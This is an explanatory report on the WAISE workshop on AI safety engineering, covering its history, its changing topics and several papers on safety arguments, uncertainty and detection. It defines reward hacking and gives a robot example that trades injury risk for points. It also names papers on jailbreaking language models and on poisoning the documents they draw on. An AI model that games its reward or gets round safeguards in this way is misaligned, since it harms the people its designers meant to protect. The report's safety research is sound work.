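# WAISE, the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, as a place to publish

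## The workshop and the safety engineering behind it

The Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) is a one-day academic meeting about building safe systems that contain machine learning. It takes place every year at SAFECOMP, a European conference on the safety, reliability and security of computers. It focuses mainly on safety-critical systems, such as train controls and car brakes, whose failure can injure people or cause serious damage. Springer publishes the accepted papers in a companion volume to the conference proceedings.

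The conference is much older than the workshop. A technical committee of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems founded it in 1979, according to general chair Barbara Gallina in SafeComp's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018). It covers fields including railways, cars, aircraft, medical devices and the process industries, according to *SafeComp 2025* (2025), an announcement by KTH, the Stockholm university that hosted that year's meeting. SAFECOMP runs as a single track, and the workshops run in parallel the day before. The conference and workshops together drew only 198 participants, half from universities and half from industry, according to the slides in SafeComp's *The 44th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security* (2025).

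WAISE first met on 18 September 2018 in Västerås, Sweden. The next editions were in Turku (2019), Lisbon (2020), York (2021), Munich (2022) and Toulouse (2023), according to the volumes listed in *International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security (SAFECOMP)*, a page of the online computer science bibliography dblp. Florence followed in 2024 and Stockholm in 2025. The ninth edition, in Valencia on 22 September 2026, was one of eight workshops scheduled for that day (SafeComp, 2026). By then SafeComp covered AI well beyond WAISE. The main conference had its own session on the safety of AI-based systems, as SafeComp's *Program At-a-Glance* (2026) shows, and one new workshop dealt with AI in embedded devices and another with people's overreliance on AI.

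### From hazard to safety case

SAFECOMP belongs to dependability, the engineering field that covers reliability, availability, safety and related properties of systems. Its working method is easiest to follow with an example, such as a car whose brake pedal sends an electronic signal to a controller, which applies the brakes.

Engineers begin by identifying hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A car's braking system has at least two: the driver presses the brake pedal and nothing happens, or the car brakes hard when nobody has pressed it. Neither is an accident in itself, since on an empty road it may harm no one.

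Next they decide how much risk is tolerable. Carmakers score each hazard on how badly it could hurt someone (0 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it matters (0 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to keep control (0 to 3). Loss of braking at speed gets the top score on all three. If no score is zero, the rating amounts to adding them up. A sum of seven gives level A, eight gives B, nine gives C and ten gives D, the strictest. The target for level D is that random hardware faults cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours of operation, or 10⁻⁸ per hour.

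Other industries accept different levels of risk. Uma Ferrell, who approves software and electronics on behalf of the US aviation regulator, pointed out in her SafeComp 2018 keynote abstract that aviation is one of the few fields to have codified its tolerance of risk. She also warned against carrying evidence from one industry to another merely because both use the same words, since even "review" can mean different things.

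The engineers derive requirements for the parts from the tolerable risk. Suppose that one brake controller fails on one trip in ten thousand. Two controllers, each able to stop the car, would fail together on one trip in 100 million (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸), but only if their failures are independent. A shared battery could make both fail at once, so much of the work is finding such common causes.

The engineers then gather evidence from reviews, calculations, tests, and experiments in which they break a component on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. Testing alone cannot show that the brake meets the target. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the engineers would need about 3/λ hours without a failure, which is 300 million hours, or some 34,000 years of continuous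 driving for one car. Most of their confidence therefore has to come from knowing how the brake works inside. They can read the specification, the circuit diagram and the code, and check each against the others.

The last step is to make a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The claim that the brake is acceptably safe sits at the top, claims about each hazard sit below it, and test reports and analyses sit at the bottom. The argument should produce assurance, which means justified confidence that the system has the property in question. An outside assessor or authority may then certify the product. Stephan Marwedel, a security expert at Airbus, described much the same sequence for aircraft in his abstract for IWASS (2026), a workshop on the safety of autonomous systems: a safety assessment yields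 requirements, engineers validate them and verify the implementation, and certification follows.

Researchers agree less about safety cases than this order suggests. In April 2024, a group of engineers and researchers spent a week discussing autonomous systems at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues later reported in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that safety cases have no standard structure. Some researchers want a formal model that a computer can evaluate and update as new data arrive from the field. Others see a safety case as a document in which people explain a risk to other people, and would keep the calculations outside it.

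### The standards

Much of this method is written into standards. IEC 61508 (second edition 2010) is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Other industries have adapted it. ISO 26262 (first edition 2011, second 2018) is the version for road vehicles and the source of the levels A to D. Both standards deal with malfunctions, such as a broken part or a software bug.

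A car can also hurt someone when nothing in it is broken. A camera facing a low sun may work as its makers intended and still miss a cyclist. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this second kind of danger under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It fits machine learning better than the older standards do, but Troubitsyna and colleagues report that the Dagstuhl participants found it "notoriously ambiguous" on the subject.

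The standards bodies have since written documents specifically for AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, is a technical report, so it describes methods and problems but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440, still in draft in 2025, is an attempt to turn that material into requirements. Thor Myklebust of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF listed both among his committees in his speaker's biography for IWASS in June 2026. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers road vehicles and accompanies ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish before reaching the consensus that a full standard needs.

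The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards, and a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Silvia Vock of Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health wrote in her abstract for the same meeting that these standards were still under development and behind schedule. In her view, regulators have to set requirements before anyone has enough operating experience and before researchers have validated ways to specify and test properties such as robustness. This leaves an unusual amount of room for research papers, because engineers working with a neural network often have to propose what evidence an assessor should expect, rather than look it up as they could for a conventional brake.

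### Why machine learning strains the method

If the car also has a camera and a neural network that recognises pedestrians and triggers the brake, the requirements become harder to specify. "Brake for pedestrians" is clear enough for a human driver, but the network receives a grid of numbers, one set for each pixel, and nobody can write down which grids contain a pedestrian. That is why engineers use machine learning for this task. Troubitsyna and colleagues called it an open challenge to get from the meaning of a requirement to its implementation in such a network.

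The developers supply examples instead of a specification. They collect images, label the pedestrians, and run an algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, until its answers match the labels. The data set then serves as the working specification. If it has very few images of wheelchair users at dusk, a reviewer who compares the requirements with the design will not find the gap, because no requirement mentioned wheelchairs or dusk.

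In a conventional controller, an engineer can usually trace a missed signal to an instruction, correct it, and work out what else depends on it. When the network misses someone, there is no faulty line of code to find, because its output depends on all its weights together. Engineers usually retrain it with more examples, which can change its behaviour on images it previously handled correctly, so evidence gathered on the old version does not automatically apply to the new one.

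That leaves testing, but test results hold only for the conditions tested. Engineers state those conditions as an operational design domain, which lists the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which they designed the system. If a network finds 99.9% of pedestrians on dry Californian streets, that is very little evidence of how well it will find them in snow. Outside its domain, the network still gives an answer instead of stopping and reporting an error. The Dagstuhl group considered how to verify decisions in unforeseen situations an unsolved problem.

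With the conventional brake, engineers avoided the 300 million hours by examining the design. They can see much less inside a neural network, so they have to rely more on tests, which were already the weak point. Redundancy also helps less. Two networks that learned from similar images may well miss the same pedestrian, and then multiplying their failure rates gives a figure that is far too low.

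Some of this is a matter of degree, since large conventional programs also have incomplete specifications and no one tests them exhaustively. But engineers can at least inspect the untested logic in a conventional program.

Another problem with the 99.9% is that it counts images, whereas safety concerns accidents. At thirty images a second, isolated misses may do no harm because the next image corrects them, but missing the same person in many consecutive images could be fatal. For this reason, Troubitsyna and colleagues called a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction in terms. Safety is a property of the whole system, and a component has only performance. Engineers need a way to derive the performance a network must reach from the safety its system must have, and the seminar found no agreed way to do this.

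The same observation suggests building a safe system around a component that nobody fully trusts. A runtime monitor, for example, watches a system in operation and triggers a safe response when a limit is crossed. The Dagstuhl participants doubted that formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically, would ever cover neural networks themselves. They had more hope for proofs about the monitors and safety wrappers around the networks, and they knew of successes with path planning. Two years later, the organisers of one of the new workshops at Valencia made the same basic complaint, describing AI models as "often opaque and non-deterministic" in SafeComp's *DAIES Workshop Tentative Program* (2026).

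### What the organisers asked for

WAISE's founders wanted to do more than extend this engineering method. In the first call for papers, WAISE (2018), they described approaches to AI safety as ranging from pure theory, meaning moral philosophy or ethics, to pure engineering practice, and they wanted to combine the two. They argued that existing safety engineering and existing law both needed revisiting. They worried most about systems that are both autonomous and inscrutable, and their examples were physical machines: autonomous vehicles, assistive robots, and industrial robots that work next to people.

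The steering committee reflected that ambition. It included Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a specialist in the safety of embedded software and self-driving cars, and three people from the debate about advanced AI. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard AI textbook and is a prominent voice on the risk of losing control of AI. Mark Nitzberg came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville has written on whether humans could control a superintelligent system. The other members were Raja Chatila, a roboticist at the Sorbonne, and Nozha Boujemaa of the French institute INRIA. The workshop's four organisers came from CEA LIST (a French technology institute), the company Atos, and the universities of York and Bath.

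The first list of topics had 29 entries, and many of them came from alignment research, the work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Five echo the headings of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a much-read 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues:

- negative side effects, the damage a system does on the way to its goal because nobody told it what to leave alone;
- reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure;
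- scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check piece by piece;
- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without disastrous errors;
- distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it works.

The list also included value alignment (making a system act according to human values), goal alignment (making it pursue the goals its designers intended) and the weaponization of AI.

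WAISE later dropped several of these entries. The call for Turku shows the first cuts, made after one year, and is still in the events calendar of edacentrum, a German association for electronic design. WAISE's *Call for Contributions* (2022) and *Call for Contributions* (2024) show the later cuts.

| Topic in the call | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | yes | no | no | no |
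| Goal alignment | yes | no | no | no |
| Weaponization | yes | no | no | no |
| Negative side effects | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Scalable oversight | yes | no | no | yes |
| Reward hacking | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Distributional shift | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Standards and certification | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Human-autonomy teaming | no | no | yes | yes |
| Formal methods | no | no | no | yes |
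| Generative AI in engineering | no | no | no | yes |

The organisers gave no reasons in the calls, and they did not simply move away from alignment. Scalable oversight disappeared from the list of topics but later returned. Reward hacking stayed throughout, although by 2024 the organisers had narrowed it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The order of the topics also changed. In 2018 negative side effects came first and standards and certification came twenty-fifth. Standards and certification moved to first in 2019 and were second in 2024.

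In the new entry on generative AI, the organisers asked only for experience in using large language models to engineer safety-critical systems, where the model is the engineer's tool. An author asking whether such a model could itself be a safe component would have to submit under another heading. At least one group seems to have done so in Stockholm. The bibliography site researchr lists the 2025 workshop papers without sorting them by workshop, but the last nine follow a break in the page numbers and appear to be WAISE's. Two of them use generative AI for safety analysis, and a third is about defending language models against jailbreaking, the practice of using prompts to get around a model's safeguards.

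By 2022 Orlando Avila-García was the only original organiser left. The five organisers that year came from York, the research company Arquimea, Lockheed Martin, the German institute Fraunhofer IKS and CEA LIST, and the same five people signed the 2024 call. Neither the 2022 call nor the 2024 call lists a steering committee.

### The papers of 2024

dblp's *43rd SAFECOMP Workshops 2024* lists the contents of the Florence volume, including eleven WAISE papers. Judging by their titles, four make an argument or propose a design, five report experiments and two describe industrial cases.

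The four arguments and designs are a position paper that questions the use of classifiers in critical systems, a method for evaluating numerical safety requirements under uncertainty, a robot architecture modelled on a psychological theory of two kinds of thinking, and a paper on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The experiments cover more varied topics. One is about a metric for pedestrian detection, and two are about out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. The other two are about security. One poisons the documents that a language model draws on, and the other looks for vulnerabilities in web code generated by language models. The case reports cover a flight controller for an inspection drone and a development process for machine learning on the railway.

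These groups overlap. A paper about evaluating requirements may well contain a worked numerical example, and a paper proposing a new metric has to argue that it matters. Length still follows the grouping fairly closely. Three of the four arguments are seven or eight printed pages long, while both case reports and every experiment except the one on poisoned documents are twelve to sixteen. None of the eleven titles mentions value alignment, reward hacking or scalable oversight, although the last two were on that year's list.

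## Papers that argue: safety arguments, uncertainty and system design

A paper whose evidence is reasoning can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, or that a common inference is invalid, but someone still has to measure whether the premises hold for a particular car or robot. Burton and Herd (2023) reported "significant debate" over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument for machine learning in something as complex as a camera system that detects obstacles for an automated vehicle. Much of the work on this problem comes from a group around Burton and Herd, at Fraunhofer IKS in Munich and the University of York.

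### What "acceptably safe" could mean

dblp's *37th SAFECOMP Workshops 2018* (2018) lists 17 papers from the first WAISE. Four have "uncertainty" in the title, and others deal with moral responsibility, autonomous weapons and whether self-driving cars could get driving licences.

*What Is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (2018), by John Bragg and Ibrahim Habli, outlines an argument that could form the basis of a safety case. The choice of rewards and costs is central to the argument. To see why that choice matters, suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per delivery and loses 1,000 points if it injures someone. If it maximises its points, it will take a shortcut that allows one extra delivery at a 1-in-2,000 risk of injury, because the expected gain is 1 point and the expected loss is half a point. Its designers have in effect set a tolerable risk of one injury per 1,000 extra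 deliveries, whether or not they thought of it that way.

The safety argument is weakest where it infers safe behaviour from sensible rewards. The robot may find a way to earn points that nobody foresaw, and it may hurt people while it is still learning. Engineers can limit its actions from outside, for example with a runtime monitor, but then much of the safety argument depends on the monitor.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning Applications* (2018), by Michael Kläs and Anna Maria Vollmer, sorts uncertainty into three sources: model fit (the errors a model makes even in good conditions), data quality (such as a dirty lens) and scope compliance (whether the system is operating in the conditions its developers planned for). Each source needs a different remedy, because a test set can measure model fit and a sensor check can detect a dirty lens, but images of dry roads provide no evidence about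 how a model will perform in snow. In practice, the same condition can fall into different categories. Fog is a data quality problem for a car whose developers planned for it, and a scope problem for any other car.

Burton and his colleagues later expressed acceptable safety as a contract. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), the contract covers the training data and the processing of the outputs as well as the trained model. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, wrote it as a rule for every input *i*:

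A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A stands for the assumptions about the surroundings, M(i) for the model's output and G for the guarantee. For instance, if the camera works and the weather is within the design limits, the model must not miss a pedestrian. No network achieves this every time, so the requirement is a minimum probability. Among the inputs that satisfy A, weighted by how often each occurs in the operational design domain, at least an agreed share must also satisfy G.

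Nobody can observe that share during development. Instead, engineers count how often the model shows some measurable property, such as giving a correct answer, on a test set. Herd and Burton put an "approximately equal" sign between the two quantities, and they use the term "assurance uncertainty" for our ignorance of how much the two differ.

### Adding uncertainty to a test result

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) address that gap in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, the most mathematical of that year's argument papers at WAISE. Many metrics are available, they argue, but it is often unclear how a metric relates to a safety requirement, what value would be good enough, and how confidently anyone can reason from the result. They propose replacing the single score with an opinion in subjective logic, a calculus that Audun Jøsang set out in a 2016 book.

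An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to one. For *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations, the standard formulas are:

- belief = r / (r + s + W)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + W)
- uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W is the prior weight, which determines how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. It is usually 2 for a yes-or-no question. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability one would assume without any evidence, usually 1/2. With these values, the expected probability of success is belief plus half the uncertainty, or (r + 1) / (r + s + 2). This is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count.

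Each opinion also corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is, given the counts. The curve gives the chance that the true rate meets a requirement. The table uses invented results and a requirement of 99%.

| Test result | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected success rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
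| No tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.833 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.917 | 10% |
| 998 of 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.997 | 99.7% |

Both tested models pass on raw score, and the one with 10 out of 10 looks better, but the opinions rank it below the other. Argument alone is enough to show, without an experiment, that comparing a bare score with a threshold is a bad rule.

The formulas do not reduce the amount of testing needed, though. After *n* trials without a failure, the expected failure rate is still 1/(n + 2), so getting it down to one in 100 million would take about 100 million flawless trials. Testing to a target that strict is as infeasible for a network as it is for the conventional brake.

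The table is based only on counts of results. Burton and colleagues also form opinions about the evidence, which they combine with their opinions about the model. Herd and Burton had demonstrated one way of doing this a few months earlier. They imagined a car that drives itself on the motorway but has to hand control back to the driver at construction sites, so the error to avoid is missing a construction sign. They trained a network on a public set of German traffic signs and tested it on 480 construction signs. It found 470, so its recall (the share of the signs present that it found) was 98%. The formulas turn this into a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004.

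Then they used trust discounting to ask how far to trust the 98%. This multiplies the belief and the disbelief each by the belief that the measurement is trustworthy, and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. They based their trust on the network's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The calibration was very good, with an average squared error of 0.004, where 0 is perfect. Even so, the lower end of the plausible range for recall fell from 95.6% to 94%, and they concluded that a safety engineer should assume at most 94%.

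Herd and Burton describe these ranges as 95% intervals, but the limits they give are those of 99% intervals. The 95% interval for 470 out of 480 runs from about 0.962 to 0.989, and its lower end is about 0.95 after discounting. Fraunhofer IKS's plain-language account of the work, *Machine Learning Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, also gives this figure.

The discounting step is a more serious problem. It leaves as much uncertainty as a test on about 225 signs would, so it discards more than half of the evidence even though the calibration score is nearly perfect. The result is also very sensitive to small inputs. Herd and Burton put the uncertainty of the calibration measurement at 0.0002, but their own formula gives 0.004 for 480 images. With 0.004, the result is equivalent to a test on about 155 signs.

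It is also unclear why calibration should count against recall at all. Herd and Burton argue that a badly calibrated network may misclassify signs and so distort the count. But the count already includes the ten misses, and there would still be ten if the network's confidence had been perfectly calibrated. Herd and Burton concede part of this when they describe the result as a measure of "subjective trust" and say that empirical work must show how well it matches the real statistical uncertainty. Until someone does that work, the 94% is best read as cautious by an unknown amount.

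### When the tests do not represent real use

Suppose that all 1,000 tests, 998 of them successful, took place on dry roads in daylight, but the car spends a tenth of its time in rain at night, where it succeeds only 90% of the time. Its true success rate is 0.9 × 0.998 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.988. That misses the 99% requirement, although the chance of meeting it in the table was 99.7%. The formulas calculate uncertainty only from the number of observations, regardless of the conditions they came from, so more tests of the same kind would make the problem worse by shrinking the uncertainty around the wrong number.

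Herd and Burton tried to deal with this by discounting recall a second time, based on how much of the operational design domain the data covered. If the data covered 99% of the combinations of conditions, the lower end of the range fell to 0.91. At 90% it fell to 0.70, roughly what a test on 16 signs would justify. Missing conditions, unlike calibration, are a good reason to distrust a score. But the size of the penalty is still arbitrary, because it depends only on how many combinations are missing, not on how often they occur or how badly the network does in them.

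The group had another approach in the same Florence volume, though at a neighbouring workshop on assurance called SASSUR. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, split the argument according to whether the assumptions hold. In ordinary probabilities, their rule is:

P(safe) = P(A) × P(safe if A) + P(not A) × P(safe if not A)

For the traffic signs, A means that the camera is working properly in the specified weather. If A holds, safety depends on the network's recall. If A fails, safety depends on whether the car notices and switches the function off. Suppose, for illustration, that A holds 90% of the time, recall is 98%, and the switch-off works half the time. The total probability of safety is then 93.2%. Raising recall to 99% would add only 0.9 percentage points, while a switch-off that worked 90% of the time would add 4. Engineers could use this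 calculation to decide what to improve first.

The difficult input is P(A). A test set of normal images provides little evidence of how often a camera will capture abnormal ones, so somebody has to estimate it. The method accepts expert judgement as well as measurements, and readers can't tell from the final number which was used.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) is the strongest recent attempt on the problem and, although not a WAISE paper, continues the same line of work. It divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain with strong wind at night, and keeps a separate opinion for each. It then combines these opinions into an overall verdict, weighting each by how often its situation is likely to occur. If the car estimates a 70% probability that it is raining, the method assigns 70% of a new observation to the rainy situations and 30% to the dry ones. When applied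 to a detector of people, cars and bicycles, the method exposed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden.

This gives a direct answer to the rain-at-night example, but it needs more data. Three conditions with two values each make eight situations. Herd and Burton's example of a design domain has seven conditions, including five states of the road surface, which make 960 combinations, twice as many as they had construction signs. Coarser situations need less data but make it harder to believe that the failure rate is roughly constant within each one. A condition that nobody thought to list, such as a sticker on the sign, gets no opinion.

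Some of the group prefer to correct the argument once the system is in use. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, considered a traffic-cone detector that had found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With so many observations the uncertainty was only 0.0008, so they added more by hand to allow for doubts about the data. They then attached to the claim a limit on the share of nearby cones that the detector may miss in a single image. Confidence in the claim rises slowly while the detector stays within the limit and falls at once when it doesn't.

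They depart from ordinary statistics on purpose. On a record of 2,440 cones, one more miss would ordinarily lower the expected success rate by only 0.0004, and it would reduce the uncertainty, because a miss is also an observation. That is correct if conditions have not changed, but a sudden run of misses may mean that they have, and then a quick penalty is safer. However, the resulting number no longer estimates a failure rate, so an assessor cannot compare it with a numerical target. The method is also harder to apply outside the simulator that Herd, Heinemann and colleagues used, which supplies the true position of every cone. A car on the road would need some other way to find out that it had missed one.

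### Designing for a component that makes mistakes

Two short position and design papers from Florence begin with the earlier questions of what engineers should require of a learned component and where in the system they should put it.

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a category, and developers usually try to make it right as often as possible. *Bringing Classifiers into Critical Systems: Are We Barking up the Wrong Tree?* (2024), a seven-page position paper by Tommaso Zoppi and colleagues, argues that this can be the wrong goal. In an invented example, one classifier always answers and is right 99% of the time. Another is right 95% of the time, declines to answer in 4.9% of cases and is wrong in 0.1%. The first is more accurate but gives ten times as many wrong answers. If the rest of the system can handle a missing answer, by slowing down or asking a person, the second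 is safer.

This reasoning requires a classifier that can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Bondavalli (2024), one of the paper's four authors, noted in slides for a meeting that February that a model's confidence score does not necessarily indicate how likely the model is to be correct. A network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer about an unfamiliar object, and then it will not decline to answer. Missing answers can also be dangerous. At thirty images a second, a 4.9% rate of missing answers comes to about three every two seconds, and a car that braked for each of them would endanger the traffic behind it. A designer could require several missing answers in a row before the car reacts, but this would delay its reaction. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on the vehicle.

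Krzysztof Czarnecki's *Dual-Process System* (2024), also seven pages long, proposes a robot architecture based on dual-process theory, a psychological theory that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. This division can simplify the safety argument. If a slow component works from explicit rules and can overrule a fast, learned one, engineers can inspect the rules and do not have to justify every output of the learned one. People think in both ways and still crash cars, so the theory is not evidence that such a robot would be safe.

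Whether that works depends on how separate the two parts are. If both rely on the same camera and detector, and the detector misses a pedestrian, the slow part will reason correctly but from the false premise that the road is empty. The two brake controllers that share a battery have the same problem. A car at 50 km/h also covers 14 metres in a second, so the fast part will sometimes have to act before the slow part has finished, and the safety argument then depends on the network.

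## Papers that measure: experiments and industrial case reports

*A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024), presented at WAISE in Florence, reports an experiment on whether a second signal could reveal when a car's detector has missed a pedestrian.

### Noticing that a pedestrian has vanished

The method relies on the fact that people do not disappear between one camera image and the next. Optical flow estimates how far each part of a picture has moved between two consecutive images. If the flow around a pedestrian changes smoothly, the person is probably still there. A sudden jump suggests that something has changed, such as a parked van now hiding half the person, and detectors often fail at such moments.

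The metric, c-flow, scores a box drawn around a pedestrian. Lyssenko and colleagues take the median horizontal flow inside the box over the last few images, fit a straight line to the values and add up the deviations from the line. They divide the latest change in the size of the box by that total, then use a sigmoid function to convert the result to a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 should indicate a sound detection, and a score near 0 should indicate a probable miss.

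The formula they print doesn't quite do this. A large deviation makes the ratio small, and a sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, so the score should move towards 0.5. Only a negative ratio would bring it below that. They normalise both quantities first, which may solve the problem, but they don't explain how they normalise them, so another team would have to guess.

For the test, they trained RetinaNet, a standard detector, on one public set of driving images and ran it on another, Argoverse 1.1. They did not try to make the detector good, because they wanted plenty of mistakes to study. Its average precision on Argoverse was about 0.35, where 1 is perfect. They extracted 142 tracks, each following one pedestrian. In 17 of the tracks, the detector missed or badly misplaced the person when a collision could have been less than two seconds away.

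With a threshold of 0.1, c-flow flagged 88% of the misses in those last two seconds and at most 1% of the correct detections. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged every miss in the final second and 94% in the second before it, but also up to 2% of the correct detections. In these tests, c-flow used human annotations to locate the missed pedestrian. A car on the road has no annotations, so Lyssenko and colleagues also tested a version that estimated the position from earlier detections. It flagged about 97% of the misses that the annotated version flagged.

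However, it needs at least two detections in the previous five images. A pedestrian whom the detector never found has no track and triggers no warning, which is the most dangerous case. The percentages are also of images, many of which show the same few people. Even if the metric had worked in all 17 critical encounters, it could fail in up to 16% of such encounters, at 95% confidence.

At thirty images a second, a 2% rate of false flags means one every 1.7 seconds while a pedestrian is close, unless the flags come in clusters. Lyssenko and colleagues examined 35 correct detections with low scores and found 14 inaccurate boxes, 12 distant pedestrians and 9 who were partly hidden. A low score therefore often marks a difficult image in which the detector was right. Developers could use low scores to choose images for retraining, but they would be a poor trigger for emergency braking.

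### How to score a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection covers a wider range of failures, since the unfamiliar input can be anything missing from the training data. Konstantin Kirchheim and Frank Ortmeier's WAISE paper, *Language Models as Reasoners for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), belongs to a series on combining neural networks with explicit reasoning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection With Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024) combines a perception network with a knowledge base written in first-order logic, a formal language for stating rules about objects. For example, a rule might be that every stop sign is red and has eight sides. If the network classifies an object as a stop sign but also as blue and round, the contradiction suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

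Somebody has to write those rules, whereas a language model already contains a good deal of everyday knowledge about stop signs. That makes it an obvious candidate for the reasoning step, but an assessor then no longer has a list of rules to check.

Researchers usually score these detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The detector gives every test input a number for how unfamiliar it seems. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher number than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

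Two detectors can have the same AUROC but fail very differently. Suppose detector A ranks 95% of unfamiliar inputs above all familiar ones, and the other 5% below all of them. Detector B ranks every unfamiliar input above 95% of the familiar ones and below the remaining 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. With B, engineers can set a threshold that catches every unfamiliar input and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. With A, they can catch every unfamiliar input only by raising the alarm on every familiar one too.

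AUROC also leaves out how often unfamiliar inputs occur. Suppose a car with detector A meets two unfamiliar situations an hour. The detector misses 5% of them, which is 0.1 per hour, or one every ten hours. Most misses will be harmless, but if one in a thousand makes the car do something dangerous, that is 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour. This rate is 10,000 times the brake's target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, although that target is meant for random hardware faults.

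To reach it, the detector could miss at most five unfamiliar situations in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 unfamiliar test cases without a miss. Those cases would also have to be representative of the unfamiliar situations the car will meet, and nobody can collect such a sample in advance.

*LSM* (2024), a paper on lane detection, shows a similar gap without any unfamiliar inputs. In one test case, a car is travelling fast and the detector places the lane accurately but does not detect it far enough ahead. Precision is still about 100%, because it measures only the accuracy of the part of the lane that the detector found.

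Newer detection methods have appeared since Florence. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier) replaces strict rules with weighted ones, so that a broken rule makes an input less probable instead of impossible. This improved a wide range of existing detectors, and the paper also shows how to learn the rules from a data set. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on images and text together, which can recognise unfamiliar images without special training for the task. *Reflexive Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2025) improves detection by such models by having them generate concepts suited to each image.

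*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* reports that scores on the usual benchmarks are now so high that they hardly distinguish one method from another, and it introduces three harder benchmarks. A ranking from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to which detector to use today. The misses-per-hour calculation still applies to the new detectors.

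### A drone and its simulator

The two industrial case reports from Florence both start with a machine that somebody wants to use. The first, *Bridging the Reality Gap* (2024), by Philippa Ryan and colleagues, is about how to make simulations for an inspection drone's learned flight controller good enough to use as safety evidence.

The reality gap is the difference between a simulation and the world it represents. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, regard some gap as inevitable because every simulator relies on abstractions and approximations. The gap is especially problematic when a controller is trained and tested in the same simulator. If the simulated wind is too gentle, the controller never learns to handle real gusts, and the tests will not reveal this weakness.

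*Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024) describes a second drone that Ryan worked on that year, with a different group. The drone surveys freshly blasted tunnels that people cannot safely enter. If it loses contact with its pilot, it has to fly back by itself, because a crash could damage the battery and ignite methane or coal dust. The first version of the return function was a conventional program that recorded the pilot's commands and played them back in reverse.

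The team wrote a formal model of the program and ran the resulting code in a simulator. They found a logic error that prevented the drone from ever reversing its commands. They also found that the drone drifted off course, which strengthened the case for requiring it to navigate by landmarks as well. Both findings are useful even if the simulator is crude, because a program that fails in an easy simulated tunnel is unlikely to do better in a real one.

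A successful simulated flight is much weaker evidence. Ryan and colleagues could not test extensively in the mine without disrupting work there, and their test space had none of the mine's heat and dust. Because of cost and safety, they limited physical tests to simple flights that would not break anything. So they had the least physical evidence about the conditions in which the drone was most likely to fail. They acknowledged that it is hard to justify the differences between simulation and reality, or to predict how much those differences should reduce confidence. The drone was experimental, and they reported no certification or routine use.

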